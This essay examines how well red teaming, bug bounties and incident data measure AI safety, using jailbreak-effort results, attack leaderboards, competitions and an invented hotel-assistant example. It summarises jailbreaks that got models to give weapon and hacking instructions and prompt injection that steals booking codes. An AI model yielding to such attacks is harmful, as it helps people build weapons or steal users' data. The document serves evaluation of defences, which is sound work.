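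Bounty staff have trouble deciding which jailbreaks are duplicates, and this also affects any rediscovery rate. If ten testers use ten differently worded notices to get the assistant to leak booking codes, the developer could count ten flaws and report a rate of 0%, or count one flaw and report 100%. The browser figures of 4% to 12% therefore can't be applied directly to jailbreaks.

If there are infinitely many jailbreaks, as Google suspects, blocking them one at a time resembles Rescorla's worst case, because an attacker is unlikely to need the exact prompt the developer has blocked. Developers should therefore judge their fixes more by how much time and skill a new attacker needs afterwards than by how many reports they have closed.

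The same weakness is also more likely to affect several AI developers. Rescorla found one case in which the programmers of two unrelated browsers had made the same mistake, but such cases were so rare that he ignored them in his analysis. They may be normal among AI models, as Brave's findings about AI browsers suggest. When many programs share a faulty software library, its maintainers can write one patch for all of them, but developers that train their own AI models must each fix their own. If one developer publishes a flaw as soon as it has fixed its own model, attackers can try it on the others.

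## Evidence from AI systems

The browser studies could at least compare the flaws people reported with the flaws attackers used. Nobody has done this for AI models, so readers have to judge red teaming, bounties and provenance work from other kinds of evidence. The table lists this evidence by how close it comes to measuring real harm, with the closest last.

| Evidence | Example from the invented hotel-booking assistant | Why it may mislead |
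|---|---|---|
| Activity counts | Testers spent 2,000 hours attacking the assistant | They may have found little, or the developer may have fixed little |
| Flaws fixed | Engineers closed all 42 reports | Attackers might never have used those flaws, or may find others |
| Harder attacks in tests | An expert needs seven hours to steal a booking code, up from ten minutes | Real thieves may use other methods, or attack another company's assistant |
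| Less misuse in deployment | Planted pages turn up in the logs half as often | Thieves may have learned to hide them |
| Fewer incidents | Guests lose half as many bookings per million | Luck, or a change in what people report |

### Activity counts and fixes

The amount of red teaming a model receives is a poor guide to how well it will resist attacks. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, OpenAI put about 5,000 hours of internal and external red teaming into GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. At least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. One company got instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and another got them after four by posing as a history student.

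The 5,000 hours of red teaming may have been useful despite these jailbreaks. How to make a petrol bomb is widely known, and the testers may have spent most of their time on more dangerous subjects. But a careless red team could also have reported 5,000 hours, so the figure doesn't show how careful the testing was.

Fixes are better evidence because the developer has to change something. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, writes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that its red teaming of GPT-5 and its work on a persuasion benchmark led OpenAI and Google to fix problems. This is FAR.AI's own account of its success, and it doesn't show that anyone would have exploited the problems.

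### A 40-fold rise in effort

The best-known evidence that attacks have become harder comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system answer forbidden requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

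AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes earlier AISI tests, from May 2024, that used simple attacks. Four unnamed models complied with harmful requests in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attack patterns five times.

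AISI attributes the progress to better safety training, extra safeguards such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Red teams and bounties contribute to that effort, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the classifiers.

Part of the 40-fold difference may have other causes. For the first system, the expert found and applied a published jailbreak, while the second system required a new one. If the published jailbreak had taken five hours to invent, the effort needed to invent one would have risen by about 40%, not 40-fold. Blocking published jailbreaks is still worthwhile, since most attackers probably copy existing methods.

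The two systems may also come from different companies, so the gap could partly reflect one company's greater investment in safeguards rather than progress over time. AISI found much less progress in some other systems and outside biology.

The difference could also be due to luck, because the comparison appears to rest on a single search per system. If the two systems were equally strong and an expert had the same chance of success in every minute of searching, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + 42), or about 2.3%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation if the two systems were chosen in advance, but a more plausible one if AISI picked a striking pair from many, since the shortest and longest of ten such searches would often differ by this much.

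Even if the whole difference is real, seven hours is only one working day for an expert. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. That time may be short, because open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones, according to external data AISI cites.

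### Later results from 2026

In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the work of expert red teamers, the hours experts need to break a model will become a poor measure of its security.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in the spring, describes how AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it explained how to make anthrax. The team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The subject and probably the model were different from those in the seven-hour result, so the shorter time doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened.

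Reported jailbreak times also depend on what the tester counts as success. A tester who stops timing at the first forbidden answer will report a much shorter time than one who needs an attack that works on most questions. The Seoul company AIM Intelligence claimed in its press release *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) that it had obtained instructions for biological and chemical weapons from Anthropic's model in half an hour. No independent confirmation seems to be public.

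FAR.AI avoided this problem by testing four models under the same conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how researchers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones per model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or hacking.

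| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The same attackers tested all four models, so differences in attackers' skill can't explain the gap. FAR.AI says the two models that held up had several independent layers of protection, but it doesn't show which developer practices produced them.

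FAR.AI left out more complex attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and it did not measure how useful the harmful answers would be. In calculating costs, it assumed that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. OpenAI may also have had an advantage, since it had already made fixes after FAR.AI red-teamed GPT-5. By the earlier formula, no successes in 1,500 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.2% for attacks like these.

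The gap matters for incidents because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If Anthropic blocks a criminal who then gets the same help from Grok, Anthropic has one fewer case of misuse, but the victim is no better off.

### Public attack competitions

In a public competition, many people attack the same models at the same time, usually for prizes. AISI and Gray Swan ran one called the Agent Security Challenge. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives figures that appear to come from it. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 unnamed models and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3.4%. Every model failed at least some of the time.

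The AI Security Institute (AISI) used data from the competition to check whether more capable models resist attacks better. It compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

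If the comparison covers all 22 models, the 95% interval runs from no relationship between capability and security to one in which capability accounts for about 40% of the differences in security. But there is no good reason to expect a new model to be more secure just because it is more capable.

Comparing competitions from different years is harder because the attackers improve too. Suppose contestants break model A in 5% of attempts in 2025 and its successor, model B, in 5% of attempts in 2026. These two rates alone can't establish whether security improved. If the organisers had also included model A in 2026 and contestants had broken it in 10% of attempts, the organisers would know that model B was twice as hard to break and that the contestants had become better. Every competition should therefore include at least one old model. Gray Swan's test of Claude models, mentioned earlier,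 allows this kind of comparison because it included both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The attack format also has to stay the same. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages. The difference in success rate between the two ranged from −35 percentage points for Nova Lite to +55 for Gemini 3 Pro. A competition that switched formats could reverse the ranking of two models that had not changed.

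### What developers' misuse reports add

Developers' logs record some of the criminal use that test results don't show, and several developers publish reports about it. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted state-backed groups that were trying to use its models for social engineering and malware. Red teams can learn from such cases which attacks to imitate, but the cases seldom reach the press unless the developer discloses them.

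The reports are a poor measure of whether misuse is falling, because developers count only the misuse they detect. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a model one year and the developer catches 30% of them. The next year, better safeguards reduce the number to 700, and better monitoring catches 60%. The developer bans 420 accounts instead of 300, a 40% increase, even though misuse has fallen by 30%.

A developer could estimate how much its software misses by having people review a random sample of conversations, under strict privacy rules, and comparing their findings with the software's. It should repeat the review each year with the same rules and publish the sample size. Piao and colleagues call OpenAI's reports a step in the right direction but want developers to share enough data for outsiders to study the harm themselves.

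### Vendor policies and 320 incidents

Incident databases come closest to counting real harm. In their study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, Piao and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from journalists, researchers and other users. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, linked 320 of them to 47 of the vendors in their sample, and compared the types of incident with the types of flaw that the vendors' policies mention.

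Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents, safety failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, misinformation 15%, and privacy violations 11%. Policies focused on technical flaws such as data leaks, prompt injection and model theft. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft emphasized model theft and inputs designed to fool a model, but the corresponding categories made up less than 10% of incidents.

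Content safety problems are the largest group of public incidents in Piao and colleagues' figures but not a majority, although they write that most incidents are of this kind. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation add up to 41%. Elsewhere they give 47% for two narrower categories, which can't be right if those categories lie within the 41%.

Companies could be paying for the wrong flaws, or they could be fixing technical flaws before anyone exploits them. In the second case, few technical incidents would reach the database, as with Chromium's list of exploited flaws. Content problems such as bias may also be less suited to bounties because they take more evidence to prove.

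Piao and colleagues point out that the database is biased towards visible and newsworthy incidents. Misinformation gets noticed because its authors want attention, while a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never discover that anyone exploited it.

### What an incident database can't count

An incident database is useful for learning what can go wrong and for finding similar cases, but much less useful for measuring how often things go wrong. It leaves out incidents that nobody notices, such as an undetected theft from mailboxes. A chatbot's insult to one politician and a flaw that exposes a million people's messages may each count as one entry. As explained earlier, databases also differ in whether they count near misses as incidents.

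Few entries reveal which safety practices the developer followed. For example, the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK department, but does not identify the models involved. If the attackers used an open-weight model, the attacks provide no evidence about the bug bounty at OpenAI or Anthropic.

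Attackers' tools are also improving quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI ran the tests without the safeguards in the public versions. If criminals get access to models this capable, incidents could rise even as every developer's safeguards improve.

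No published study appears to relate an AI developer's safety practices to its incident rate. A simple comparison using Piao and colleagues' data would probably make bounties look harmful. Google and Meta are among the vendors that most actively encourage reports of AI flaws, and Google was also named most often in discrimination cases and Meta in cases of safety failures. They have billions of users and a lot of press coverage, which could easily explain both their elaborate bounties and their many incidents.

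### The claim of "60% fewer" incidents

Companies that sell red teaming do claim to have evidence that it reduces incidents. Mindgard's *The State of AI Red Teaming in 2026* (2026) is a list of 50 statistics, three of which concern savings for customers:

| Claim | Mindgard's source | The closest match |
|---|---|---|
| AI-mature companies have 60% fewer AI-related security incidents | Vectra AI | The same percentage in an article by Obsidian Security, with no source |
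| Red teaming cut incidents by 67% and saved $2.4 million in breach costs | Obsidian Security | $2.4 million in avoided audit penalties, in a study of a different product |
| Red teaming could save up to $1.9 million per breach | TotalAssure | $1.93 million per breach from using AI and automation in defence |

Obsidian Security's *AI Red Teaming* applies the 60% figure to organisations with "mature AI red teaming programs". The article doesn't say how many organisations took part, who counted the incidents, what counted as an incident or what period the figure covers. No underlying study seems to be public, and without one the figure is very weak evidence.

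The $2.4 million may come from Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, a study Obsidian commissioned of its software for securing online business applications. Forrester interviewed customers and modelled the results for one composite organisation, which avoided $2.4 million in audit penalties over three years. In Obsidian Security's summary of the study, breach exposure falls by 20%, not 67%. Unless the identical amount is a coincidence, someone relabelled the modelled audit penalties as breach costs and credited red teaming with avoiding them.

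IBM reports that companies using AI and automation in their defences save an average of $1.93 million per breach. This may be the origin of the $1.9 million, but IBM's figure does not measure savings from red teaming.

This question would be hard to answer even with a properly conducted survey, because companies that pay for red teaming, like firms with bounties, probably differ from others in many ways. For example, they may detect more of the incidents they have, which would make red teaming look less effective than it is.

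Mindgard also argues that an average red-team engagement costs $16,000, while a single prompt injection can cost over $100,000. For a $100,000 loss, the engagement pays for itself only if it lowers the probability of that loss by at least 16 percentage points, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Counts and rates

The number of incidents can rise even when the rate per task improves. Suppose the hotel assistant completes 400 million tasks in one year and causes 80 incidents, then completes 600 million tasks in the next and causes 100. Incidents rise by 25%, but use rises by 50%, so the rate falls by about 17%, from 0.200 to 0.167 incidents per million tasks.

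The result depends on the measure of use. Prompt injection can steal booking codes only when the assistant has access to a mailbox. If tasks with mailbox access rose by just 10%, and all the incidents were such thefts, the rate per relevant task rose by about 14% (1.25 / 1.10 ≈ 1.14). A developer that chose its measure after seeing the results could report whichever figure it preferred.

The share of incidents that gets reported can also change. If journalists find a fifth of all incidents one year and a third the next, the public count will rise by two thirds even if safety hasn't changed.

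### Why rare events prove little

Small incident counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose a developer starts a bounty and incidents fall from 20 to 14 the next year, with no change in use. If the bounty had no effect, each of the 34 incidents was equally likely to occur in either year. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would happen about 39% of the time, so the fall is weak evidence that the bounty worked.

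If incidents fall from 200 to 140, the percentage drop is the same but the evidence is much stronger, because a split this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 700 times.

The ratio of the two counts, *b*/*a*, gives an estimate of the size of the effect. Its logarithm has a standard error of roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). With *a* = 20 and *b* = 14, the 95% interval runs from a 65% fall to a 39% rise. With *a* = 200 and *b* = 140, it runs from a 44% to a 13% fall.

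The next table gives the number of incidents a developer needs in the first year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real fall in the incident rate | Incidents needed in the first year |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 |
| 30% | About 150 |
| 10% | About 1,500 |

A developer with 20 incidents a year would detect a real 30% fall in their number only about one time in six. These calculations assume that incidents are independent, but they often aren't. In the 2026 break-ins, one contractor's faulty test environment led to incidents at several developers. If incidents usually come in pairs, a developer needs about twice as many to detect the same fall.

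Counting incidents cannot give a useful estimate of the risk of the worst kinds of harm. If nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon for three years, the true rate could still be as high as one a year at 95% confidence. Waiting for enough attacks to get a better estimate would defeat the purpose of the safeguards. Decisions about biological risk therefore have to be based on how hard the model is to jailbreak and how much it would help an attacker.

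### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could still measure how a bounty affects more common incidents, such as an assistant sending private data to the wrong person. There are too few leading AI developers for a useful comparison, but many more companies build products on their models. Piao and colleagues found vendors with no public reporting channel, and a study could recruit some of them.

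Suppose 90 companies take part for three years. In the first year, none has a bounty. At the start of the second year, a randomly chosen 45 launch one, and the other 45 follow at the start of the third. Every company eventually gets a bounty, which makes it easier to recruit them. Random selection keeps a recent breach or an unusually good security team from influencing which companies launch early.

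The researchers would compare the change in the first group with the change in the waiting group. If the first group's rate falls from 4 to 3 incidents per million tasks while the waiting group's rises from 4 to 5 because attackers are getting better, the first group's rate would probably have reached 5 without the bounty. The best estimate is then that the bounty prevented 40% of incidents (2 out of 5). The change in the first group alone would suggest that it prevented only 25%.

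The researchers should define an incident before the study begins and keep that definition for all three years. An incident could be any case in which an assistant disclosed private data, spent money or changed an account without its user's permission. The people who classify cases shouldn't know whether the company had a bug bounty. The researchers should measure use by counting the tasks in which the assistant had enough access to cause such an incident.

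The researchers can't rely on the bounty to find incidents, because launching one gives people a new way to report them. A company could appear to get worse only because more of its incidents are reported. Instead, independent reviewers should check the same number of randomly chosen tasks at every company each month, along with customer complaints.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall in incidents, the study would need about 270 in each group in the first year, or six per company, and more if they cluster. The definition of an incident therefore has to include fairly minor cases, such as misdirected emails. Researchers would learn whether bounties prevent these cases, and would have to assume that something similar holds for more serious harm.

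The researchers could also have a separate team attack every product each year and grade its findings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale that might help, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores jailbreaks for hacking on the same four factors as Anthropic's draft scale, and both scales compare jailbreaks with the tools available at the time. For this study, the researchers would have to compare every jailbreak with the tools available in the first year, or the same jailbreak could score lower in the third year.

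A large developer could use a similar design to test external red teaming. It could give 40 new product features its normal internal tests, choose 20 of them at random for an additional external red team, and compare the two groups' incidents per use over the following six months. No feature would get less testing than it does now. Forty features would probably produce too few incidents for a clear answer, so several developers would have to combine their results.

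Attackers could distort either study by moving from protected products to unprotected ones. If the bounty shifts 30 thefts from the first group to the waiting group, the comparison will show a large benefit even though the total has not changed. The researchers should therefore also track total thefts across both groups and, if possible, at similar companies outside the study.
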